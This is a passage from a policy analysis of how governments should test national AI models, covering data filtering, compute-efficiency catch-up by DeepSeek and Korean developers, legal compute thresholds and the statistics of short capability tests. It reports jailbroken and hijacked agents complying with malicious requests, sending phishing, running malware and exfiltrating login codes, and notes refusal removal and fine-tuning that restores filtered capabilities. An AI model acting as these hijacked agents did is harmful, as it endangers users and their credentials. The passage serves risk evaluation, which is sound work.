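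In October 2026 AISI summed up filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". That is fair, though the team trained each model only once and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Recovery also took more resources in larger models, so the resources needed could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones.

Work on Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, suggests the same. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that fine-tuning partly restored abilities the developers had tried to remove by filtering the training data, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that some harmful knowledge may remain in a model after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

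A newer approach confines dangerous knowledge to separate parts of the model, which the developer removes before release. AE Studio (2026), which developed one version with Anthropic, says the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. This claim comes from the company's own press release, so a government shouldn't rely on it until others have repeated the test.

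A state that trains its model from scratch, as Switzerland does, can use either approach. A state that adapts a foreign model gets whatever the original developer left in it. In either case, the government would need a capability test to find out whether the filtering had worked.

### Better tools and larger budgets

Extra attempts did little to improve gpt-oss's results. Choosing its most common answer from many attempts did not raise its biology scores, and none of the additional techniques OpenAI tried in cyber raised the score by more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

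Other models have gained much more from a larger budget, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in Lyptus's cyber tests. AISI also finds, in *More compute, more capability*, that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. One likely reason for the difference is that gpt-oss often gave up early, so it had little use for a larger budget. A national model with the same fault might gain little at first but much more once someone trained it to persist.

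Users can get these gains without changing the weights, so no tamper-proof safeguard would prevent them. The gains also continue after release because other developers keep building tools that work with any model.

### Why anyone would start from a national model

Supporters of light checks have a good reply to most of this. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could start from a stronger open one, so the improved national model would still not be an attacker's best option.

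Suppose the best open model is 50 points behind the frontier in some skill and a national model is 100 points behind. If fine-tuning closes 40% of each gap, they end up 30 and 60 points behind. The open model is still ahead, and even without fine-tuning, at 50 points behind, it would beat the fine-tuned national model.

The same numbers lead to a different conclusion for a government worried about a fixed threshold. If the danger begins 70 points below today's frontier, the national model is safely below the threshold at release but above it after fine-tuning. A test of the released version would wrongly suggest that the model stays below the threshold, even though its marginal risk is still close to zero.

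The reply also depends on people choosing the strongest model to modify. The altered models in The Irish Times article included versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, neither of which was among the strongest open models by May 2026. Presumably people chose them because they were familiar and ran on ordinary hardware. This is a reason to doubt that people choose models by strength alone, but it is little reason to think they would choose an obscure national one.

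Supporters of early testing argue that a national model could still be the best starting point because of its licence, its language or its data. The licence is the weakest of these reasons, because criminals will ignore it and honest users already have strong alternatives. Keenable's *Permissively Licensed Open-Weight Models Over 30B With GPQA Scores*, a rough inventory with some conflicting entries, lists eight large models with permissive licences from February to August 2026, including GLM-5.2.

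Language is a more plausible reason to start from a national model. Naver's model did well on questions about Korean culture, so a Korean speaker might get a better result by starting from it. But a skilled team could fine-tune a stronger model in Korean or work in English. None of these studies compared a national model with a leading open model in the national language after giving both the same further training.

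Specialist data is the strongest reason to test national models that trail the frontier. In the protein experiment, the models learned to handle a family of viruses mainly from data on that family, and did not pick up the skill from data on other families. If a national model were trained on chemical or biological records that no other developer had, it might be able to do things that a stronger general model could not. But protein models are very different from chatbots, so the experiment is only indirect evidence.

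Whether the data is public also matters. An attacker could use public data to train a stronger model, so the national one would offer no advantage. Guerra, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), is more worried about open biological data and tools, including those from universities and research institutes, than about data that drug companies keep private. But if a public laboratory shared unpublished records with the national developer, releasing the model's weights could make some of the information in those records public.

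Specialised biological models from the same institutes may deserve attention before the national chatbot. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds safeguards in 95% of notable frontier language models but only 1.4% of notable biological models of other kinds.

There is little direct evidence on any of this for national models. Apertus's testers used copies with the refusals removed, which is more than many developers do, but testing those copies doesn't show what capabilities further training could add. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

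Cost is part of the problem. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model in its comparison, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the computing cost of such tests and the lack of infrastructure for running them on many models. A small institute could still learn a good deal without a million-dollar budget. Most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so testing a copy of the national model with those two changes might reveal much of what a determined user could achieve. The government could also ask the model's developer whether the training data included unpublished chemical or biological records. If it did, the existence of stronger open models would be much less reassuring.

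## How followers catch up: DeepSeek and Korea

The crossing-date formula treats a follower's lag as fixed, but the lag can change. If it shrinks, a crossing date calculated from the old lag will be too late. A developer can catch up by reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, using methods that others have published, training on a stronger model's answers, starting from somebody else's weights, or getting more chips.

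### Less computing power for the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

Operations needed = original operations / gᵗ

With a threefold gain each year, a capability that needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4, would need a twenty-seventh of that three years later, or about 7 × 10²³. That is about a ninth of the operations used to train the larger version of the first Apertus model.

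Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold yearly gain in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long it would take for a training run the size of the larger Apertus model's to be enough.

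| Estimate | Yearly gain | Operations needed after three years | Time until an Apertus-sized run is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 8.8 × 10²³ | 13 months |
| Threefold example | 3 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| Amodei | 4 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 8 months |

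After three years, the slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of about 25. Even for a project with a fixed budget, the estimates leave more than a year of uncertainty about when it could reach a given level of capability. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute will also miss increasingly capable models.

These figures describe what a team could do with the best current methods, which many teams don't have. They may also be too optimistic for small projects. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to methods that help mainly at large scale, and they estimate much slower progress for small models.

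Extra chips multiply the efficiency gain. South Korea is raising its support for its national developers from 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips to about 1,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). That 30% increase is worth about three months of progress at the threefold rate. If a government repeated it every six months for a project that can use 7 × 10²³ operations today, the project's computing budget would grow by 70% a year. With the efficiency gain included, its effective budget would grow about fivefold a year, and it would reach the 2 × 10²⁵ level in two years instead of three.

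### Borrowing from other developers

A follower can read about many efficient methods instead of discovering them. DeepSeek described its V3 and R1 models in detailed technical reports. It used and helped refine a method called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token. The Korean start-up Motif Technologies built its Motif 3 model this way. Asia Business Daily reports that the model has 314 billion parameters but uses 13.2 billion of them at a time, about 4%.

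Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can transfer skills that are expensive to develop. For its R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek trained two copies of an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, one by trial and error on reasoning problems and the other on answers written by R1. On problems from a mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47% and the second 72.6%. Distillation is a good way to approach the stronger model's level, but it is much less clear that it can help a model overtake it.

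American companies accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its training data would have included some text written by AI.

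The accusers sell competing products, and outsiders can't inspect their logs, so it is hard to know how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's progress. This may not matter much for a national developer, because it can distil from open-weight models such as R1 without the risk of a provider cutting off its access.

Starting from somebody else's weights is quicker still. A state that adapts a leading Chinese model could roughly match it within weeks, even if the state's previous model was years behind. The new model would add little risk beyond that of the original, but a government that judged it by its predecessor would badly underestimate what it could do.

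South Korea forbids this in its national programme. The science ministry requires developers to design the model, build the dataset and train from newly initialised weights, ZDNet Korea reports. In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud for failing the weights requirement, although its total score was among the top four of the five teams.

Accounts of what Naver did differ. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, the ministry said Naver had fine-tuned foreign models. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, say Naver had borrowed only its vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. These are separate networks that turn images and sound into input for the language model. Naver said it could replace them at any time. Kan and colleagues add that the ministry settled its unclear rule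 only after the teams had submitted their models, allowing foreign designs but not foreign weights. Their account is more specific and probably right. If so, the borrowed parts would have made little difference to what Naver's model could do with text.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, a new kind of model that OpenAI had introduced with o1 about four months earlier, in September 2024. DeepSeek estimated that V3's training run cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, excluding earlier research and experiments.

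CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

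CAISI later published the scores side by side, showing DeepSeek's progress over 2025. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (August) | GPT-5 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security holes) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
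| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 |

DeepSeek updated R1 without renaming it, and the model's score on the Cybench cybersecurity benchmark more than doubled in four months. Its odds of solving a task rose 2.7-fold. A thorough cyber test of the January version would have been badly out of date by June. General knowledge scores barely moved, so anyone tracking DeepSeek by MMLU-Pro would have missed the change.

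DeepSeek's models did worse on security than on capability. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

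Ticong also notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, so the results leave out any filters on the company's online service.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", but that soon stopped being true on cost. In September 2025 CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 for 35% less. When CAISI tested V4 Pro the following April, DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

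V4's eight-month lag in capability matches CAISI's trend for Chinese models since o1. By this measure, Chinese developers have kept pace since R1 but have not caught up.

CAISI's reports have come out faster over time:

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About eight months |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About four months |
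| V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About six weeks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Five weeks |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most |

All these reports appeared after the weights were public. A government that pays for a model can insist on testing it before release, which CAISI can't do with a Chinese company.

Most countries would find DeepSeek's record hard to repeat. The company grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls cut off the supply. It can recruit from China's large pool of AI engineers. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking notes that a growing number of Chinese companies work at the domestic frontier, so people and ideas can move between them. DeepSeek also has a home market of more than a billion internet users. Switzerland has nine million people,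 so a Swiss company that wants a comparable number of users has to win them abroad, in competition with American and Chinese models.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea is the best test of whether a state can make up for these disadvantages. Its government announced a contest for national models in June 2025 and chose five teams from 15 applicants that August: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three of the teams and spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts.

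The ministry judges each round on benchmarks (40 points), expert reviews (35) and user tests (25). In January 2026 LG came first in all three, and the ministry removed NC AI, which came last, and Naver. That left it a team short, so it added Motif in February. On 18 August it cut Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). It plans to choose the final two early in 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

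Motif was eliminated despite having the highest benchmark score of the four. Kan and colleagues say it ranked last with both the experts and the users, but they criticize the user tests for not being blind and the expert criteria for being vague. The deputy minister attributed the elimination to a relatively low usability score.

Motif's progress is the strongest evidence from the Korean programme that followers can catch up quickly and cheaply. The company has fewer than 30 people and has raised $17 million. It released its first model, with only 2.6 billion parameters, in June 2025. Thirteen months later it released Motif 3, which Kan and colleagues call the best open-weight model from outside China. They estimate that all the computing for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices.

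The state supplied much of what Motif lacked. Kan and colleagues report that Motif alone was allocated 768 B200 chips, so the ministry's figures apparently apply to each team. If each chip sustains 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, 768 of them can do about 10²⁵ operations in six months. That is more than the total for Apertus 1.5, though Motif needed some of it for experiments. Motif also began with relevant expertise because it came out of Moreh, which makes software for AI computing.

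The most capable model to come out of the tournament is no longer competing, but people can still download its weights. If the government tested only the models still in the tournament, it would skip the one most likely to be dangerous. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave Korea to find money and chips, which would make later versions harder for the government to test.

### Whether Korea's gap narrowed

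The ministry says Korea is catching up. Between the two rounds, the gap between the world's best model and Korea's best on the Artificial Analysis index narrowed from 19 points to 16, according to OhmyNews. In January, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and LG's K-EXAONE scored 32. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and Motif 3 scored 47, according to 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*.

But the index changed between the rounds. The January scores fit the scale of version 4.0, on which top models scored about 50. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, which upgraded three of the tests, dropped one and gave more weight to work as an agent. In August, it released version 4.1.1 with better grading software, which raised scores slightly. Kim (2026) confirms in *Motif3 Ranks No. 1 in Global AI Evaluation* that Motif 3 scored 47 on that version.

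A change of benchmark version can easily shift scores by more than three points. A small Motif model with 12.7 billion parameters scored 45 in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. By late January, after the move to version 4.0, ZDNet Korea reported its score as 24. The June changes were smaller, but we would have to score the January models on the August version to know whether those changes helped or hurt the Korean models. The narrowing of the gap from 19 points to 16 is therefore weak evidence that Korea is catching up.

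The choice of Korean model matters even more. After the ministry cut Motif, the best model left in the contest was Upstage's Solar Open 2, which scored 37 and left the programme 26 points behind Opus 5. Eight days later, the gap was 21 points if one counts Solar Pro 4, another Upstage model, which scored 42, according to Kim (2026), in *AAII*.

LG AI Research has gained the least on this index from its computing power. It more than tripled the size of its model, from 236 billion parameters to 750 billion, and LG's own average over 24 benchmarks rose from 63.3 to 70.1, with gains of about 30% in coding. Yet K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 on the August index, one point below the much smaller original's score in January. The two scores come from different versions of the index, so the drop doesn't mean that the model got worse.

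LG's research co-director, Woohyung Lim, conceded that the gains might look modest but called the larger size a necessary step (안 and 서, 2026). He said that small models alone would not close the gap with the big technology companies. He may be right about the frontier, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the same index in August (Willison, 2026), 21 points ahead of LG's model, which is nearly 28 times as large.

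The Qwen result also matters for marginal risk, because a model with 27 billion parameters can run on a single powerful graphics card. An attacker with little hardware therefore has less reason to turn to a Korean model. Motif 3 was behind several other free models, including GLM-5.2 and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both scored 53.

GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with a closed model from early March. Motif 3, which came out in July, scored 47, so as a rough minimum it was more than four months behind the closed frontier. That is still a small lag for a national model, though the estimate is based on a general index.

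### Catch-up as the exception

Motif is unusual even within Korea, where three of the four national models in August scored 37 or less. All four still scored higher than the main European and Canadian models, OhmyNews reports, and only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40. At the time, Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026 included none from any other country. For 2025, the Stanford AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, with Korea third, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*.

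An early success doesn't guarantee that a country will keep up. Abu Dhabi's largest Falcon was among the strongest open models when it came out in 2023, but as of August the UAE had no model on Epoch's 2026 list. Apertus has improved, yet it still trails other common open models in cyber capabilities. Most national models are still well behind, even though most of their developers have had years of falling costs, published methods and free weights to draw on.

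Catch-up is therefore the exception among national models, and neither governments that sponsor a weak model nor supporters of early testing should treat DeepSeek's path as typical. But the average is only weak support for light checks, because a single team can depart from it within a year. A forecast in June 2025 based on Motif's size, funding or first model would have failed to predict Motif 3.

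Korea's developers may also get more resources. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet in August that the elimination contest could not continue in its present form, and the government plans to provide more chips and data next year for a top-tier model. Korea has also announced $919 billion of investment in data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. Motif's chips drew less than two megawatts. If 1% of the new capacity went to a national model, its developer would have more than 40 times as much power as Motif had, equivalent to over three years of efficiency gains at threefold a year. Much of the capacity will probably go to American companies.

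A government can find out which kind of developer it has by asking, before each release, how much computing power the developer used, whose weights it started from and whose outputs it trained on. If any of the answers has changed sharply since the previous model, the developer's past lag behind the frontier is no longer a safe reason for a light check.

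## What light checks and full evaluations can detect

The table lists seven kinds of test in rough order of cost. The cheapest light check is to look at a developer's training records. The most expensive part of a full evaluation can take months in a laboratory. The dollar figures are estimates by Britain's AISI for running its cyber tests on four models at advertised prices.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Time or cost | What it misses |
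|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | The developer's records | Above or below a line | Almost nothing | Efficient training, borrowed skills, specialised models |
| General benchmark score | Public questions and tasks | An overall score or rank | Little, since others often publish it | Uneven abilities, training on the test |
| Automated question sets | Private questions with an expert's marking scheme | Marks by subject | A few days, or up to two weeks with checking | Whether a person could carry out the advice |
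| Agent tasks | A model with tools and a target computer | Share of tasks solved | $0.28 to $15.17 per task | Long operations |
| Cyber ranges | A simulated network and a large token budget | Steps completed | $1.19 to $85 per run, plus construction | Active defenders, attacks that humans and models share |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists who probe the model | A detailed account of the help it gives | One to several weeks | Rare behaviour, topics nobody tried |
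| Human uplift trials | Volunteers with and without the model | Difference in success | Months | Small effects, tasks outside the trial |

Light checks can cover many topics, while full evaluations measure something closer to real harm. In *Early lessons*, AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It uses them as an indication of what red-teaming and human trials would find. Human trials also help testers decide which scores on a light check should concern them. A low score is evidence only about the skill tested, because AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking.

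General scores can fail to show a change at all, as happened when DeepSeek's R1 improved at hacking. A question set can also be too short to give a reliable score. Specialists averaged 38% on AISI's private biology set, which has more than 280 questions. A model of the same ability would usually score within six points of that on 280 questions, but on 30 questions it could easily score anywhere from 21% to 55%. A government with a 30-question test could therefore mistake an expert-level model for a poor one.

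In red-teaming, specialists either work through the known steps of a crime with the model or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. This reveals far more than a score does, but AISI usually tries each scenario only once.

Human trials need many people. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet-only group finished the core tasks. A trial would need about 400 people in each group, roughly five times as many as theirs had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of those odds. If each person had the same 39 four-hour sessions, participants would spend a total of about 125,000 hours in the laboratory.

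### Computing-power thresholds in law

Several laws already use the lightest check, which is to count the operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51* as it stood in July 2026. Such a model counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has to evaluate it and reduce the risks. A much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

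South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute for its safety duties. For these duties to apply, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The developer must then send the science ministry the results of its own risk assessment. For at least the first year, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life. A smaller system can still face separate duties if people use it for sensitive purposes such as deciding on loans.

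*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. But it requires published assessments of catastrophic risk only from developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A university consortium whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

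These lines cover few national models, if any. Training Apertus 1.5 took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's line, though a successor would need only about a third more to cross it. Motif 3 and the other Korean models have no published training totals, but we can estimate a rough limit. The 768 chips that the Korean government allocated to Motif can do about 10²⁵ operations in six months. At that rate they would need more than four and a half years to reach Korea's line of 10²⁶, and even 1,000 chips would need three and a half. To cross it, a Korean developer would therefore need many more chips than the state has supplied.

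Motif 3 may be well below the EU's threshold too. If it were trained on 17 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus 1.5, training would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the Apertus figure. This estimate assumes six operations per token for each of the 13.2 billion parameters in use, and further training by trial and error would add to it. Kan and colleagues still consider Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China, so a regulator who ranked Motif 3 and Apertus 1.5 by training compute could easily put them in the wrong order.

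The same thing happens with stronger models. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with less, although the two Chinese models are nearly three years newer and far more capable.

### The case for and against computing-power thresholds

A compute threshold has practical advantages over a capability test. A developer can predict before training whether the law will apply, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. Under California's law, officials who recommend changes to its definitions should consider early warning, simplicity and outside verification, among other qualities. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says regulators should adjust the threshold over time. The EU also counts computing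 power used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune toward the threshold.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that capability now depends on much besides training compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the thresholds. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is a particular problem because the EU's rule seems to count the operations a developer uses to produce those answers, but presumably not the far larger number used to train the stronger model.

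By contrast, Kim and Omaar (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a study for the think tank ITIF on the Korean law, that compute thresholds and similar reporting rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable. They would presumably object even more strongly to a lower threshold, which would put more developers through the same process.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover more national models, but it would not distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for instance, the EU threshold would cover the larger Apertus model, which a security firm found to be of limited use to an attacker. A small model that its developer had trained for hacking could still fall below it.

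South Korea may soon have a model of this kind. The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* reports that the science minister wants a security-focused model for public bodies. Two consortia are competing to build it, one led by SK Telecom and Upstage and the other by Naver Cloud and LG, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). The name K-Mythos refers to Anthropic's Mythos model. A model that can find and understand security holes for defenders could also help attackers, so the project's success would be a reason to test the model for attack skills. A general ranking or a count of operations would be of little use for detecting those skills.

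The Commission can designate a model below the thresholds as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It would consider factors listed in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the number of parameters, the data, and the types of input and output (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a national model a year behind would not qualify, even if it could do serious harm. The Commission would have to argue that the model's impact was equivalent, for example because a great many businesses relied on it.

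California's legislators openly made the same choice. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but wrote that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might require another law. Officials must recommend updates every year, starting by 2027, to keep the definition at the frontier. The threshold is therefore more likely to rise than fall, which would move it further from most national models.

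These laws are reasonable ways to identify frontier models, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this is the purpose of the EU's threshold. They were not designed to find a weaker model that has crossed a fixed level of danger, so a government should not take the absence of a legal duty as evidence that its model is safe.

### The EU's relief for models no riskier than an assessed one

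The EU has also turned the marginal-risk argument into a rule. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, eases several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer does not need independent outsiders to evaluate the model or have to give them free access afterwards. The developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

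A new model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't matter for risk. Finally, the developer must know of no difference between the two models, such as in design or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

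In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model. If it shows that the largest is safe, it can get relief for the smaller ones, provided it protects them in a similar way. A national developer rarely has a stronger model of its own to point to. It would have to use somebody else's, which the code allows only if the developer has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the parameters. Downloading the weights supplies the parameters, but not necessarily the other information.

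The reference model must also have completed the code's full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. Kimi K3 is too recent for the second route, so it would qualify only if Moonshot had completed the assessment and report. DeepSeek's R1-0528 is old enough, so it might serve as a reference without an assessment under the code, unless there were other reasons to think its risks unacceptable. This exception for older models is a weakness because it allows comparison with a model whose danger may never have been measured.

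The requirement that a new model score no higher than its reference on every benchmark is strict. If the two models are equally capable and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten benchmarks, the new model will score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰). Such a model would pass only if "negligible" error were interpreted generously. A clearly weaker model would pass easily, so the rule suits a typical national model well, provided that the benchmarks cover the abilities that matter.

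The code goes further on protection against theft, dropping those duties altogether for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, excludes information that people can already get elsewhere only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer there could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that Kimi K3 would give the same one.

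### How often a short test misses a dangerous model

Suppose a model can complete a simulated attack on one attempt in ten. A tester who runs it once will see it fail 90% of the time. If a model's success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails every one of n runs is:

Chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten runs this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A tester would need 29 runs to bring it below 5%.

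The same formula gives an upper limit on a model's success rate when it fails every run. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The table gives this upper limit for different numbers of runs, along with the cost at AISI's estimated prices for a run of 100 million tokens, which were about the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

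| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10 model | Cost, Opus | Cost, GLM-5.2 | Cost, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | $850 | $460 | $12 |
| 29 | 10% | 5% | $2,465 | $1,334 | $35 |
| 100 | 3% | Under 0.01% | $8,500 | $4,600 | $119 |
| 300 | 1% | Practically zero | $25,500 | $13,800 | $357 |

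A clean result means more if there was already good reason to think the model harmless. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model can complete the attack one time in ten, and suppose that otherwise it can never complete it. If m is the chance that the test misses a capable model, then after a clean result:

Remaining probability = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

| Probability before the test | After 10 failed runs | After 29 failed runs |
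|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 26% | 4.5% |

Ten runs may well be enough for a model far behind the level of concern. But if a model is due to reach that level at about the time of its release, there is still about a one-in-four chance that it already has the ability even if it fails all ten runs. Much of the disagreement over light checks is about which row of this table a national model belongs in.

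Testers can learn more from each run by recording how far the model got. GLM-5.2 completed none of its ten attacks on AISI's simulated company, and Kimi K3 completed one. A model with a true success rate of 5% would complete no attacks in about 60% of such tests and exactly one in about 32%, so these results alone hardly distinguish the two models. The average number of steps completed, 11 for GLM-5.2 and 17 for Kimi K3, is better evidence that Kimi K3 was stronger. AISI recommends partial scores because they can show that a model is approaching a threshold before it gets there.

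### Running a test and building one

At these prices, cost is a poor reason to do only one run. Even 300 attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $14,000. The figures are approximate because AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services, but even if a government paid several times as much, the total would be small compared with the cost of training.

Individual tasks are cheaper still. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Five attempts at each of AISI's 70 narrow tasks would cost about $2,100 at GLM-5.2's price and $100 at V4 Pro's, though harder tasks probably cost more.

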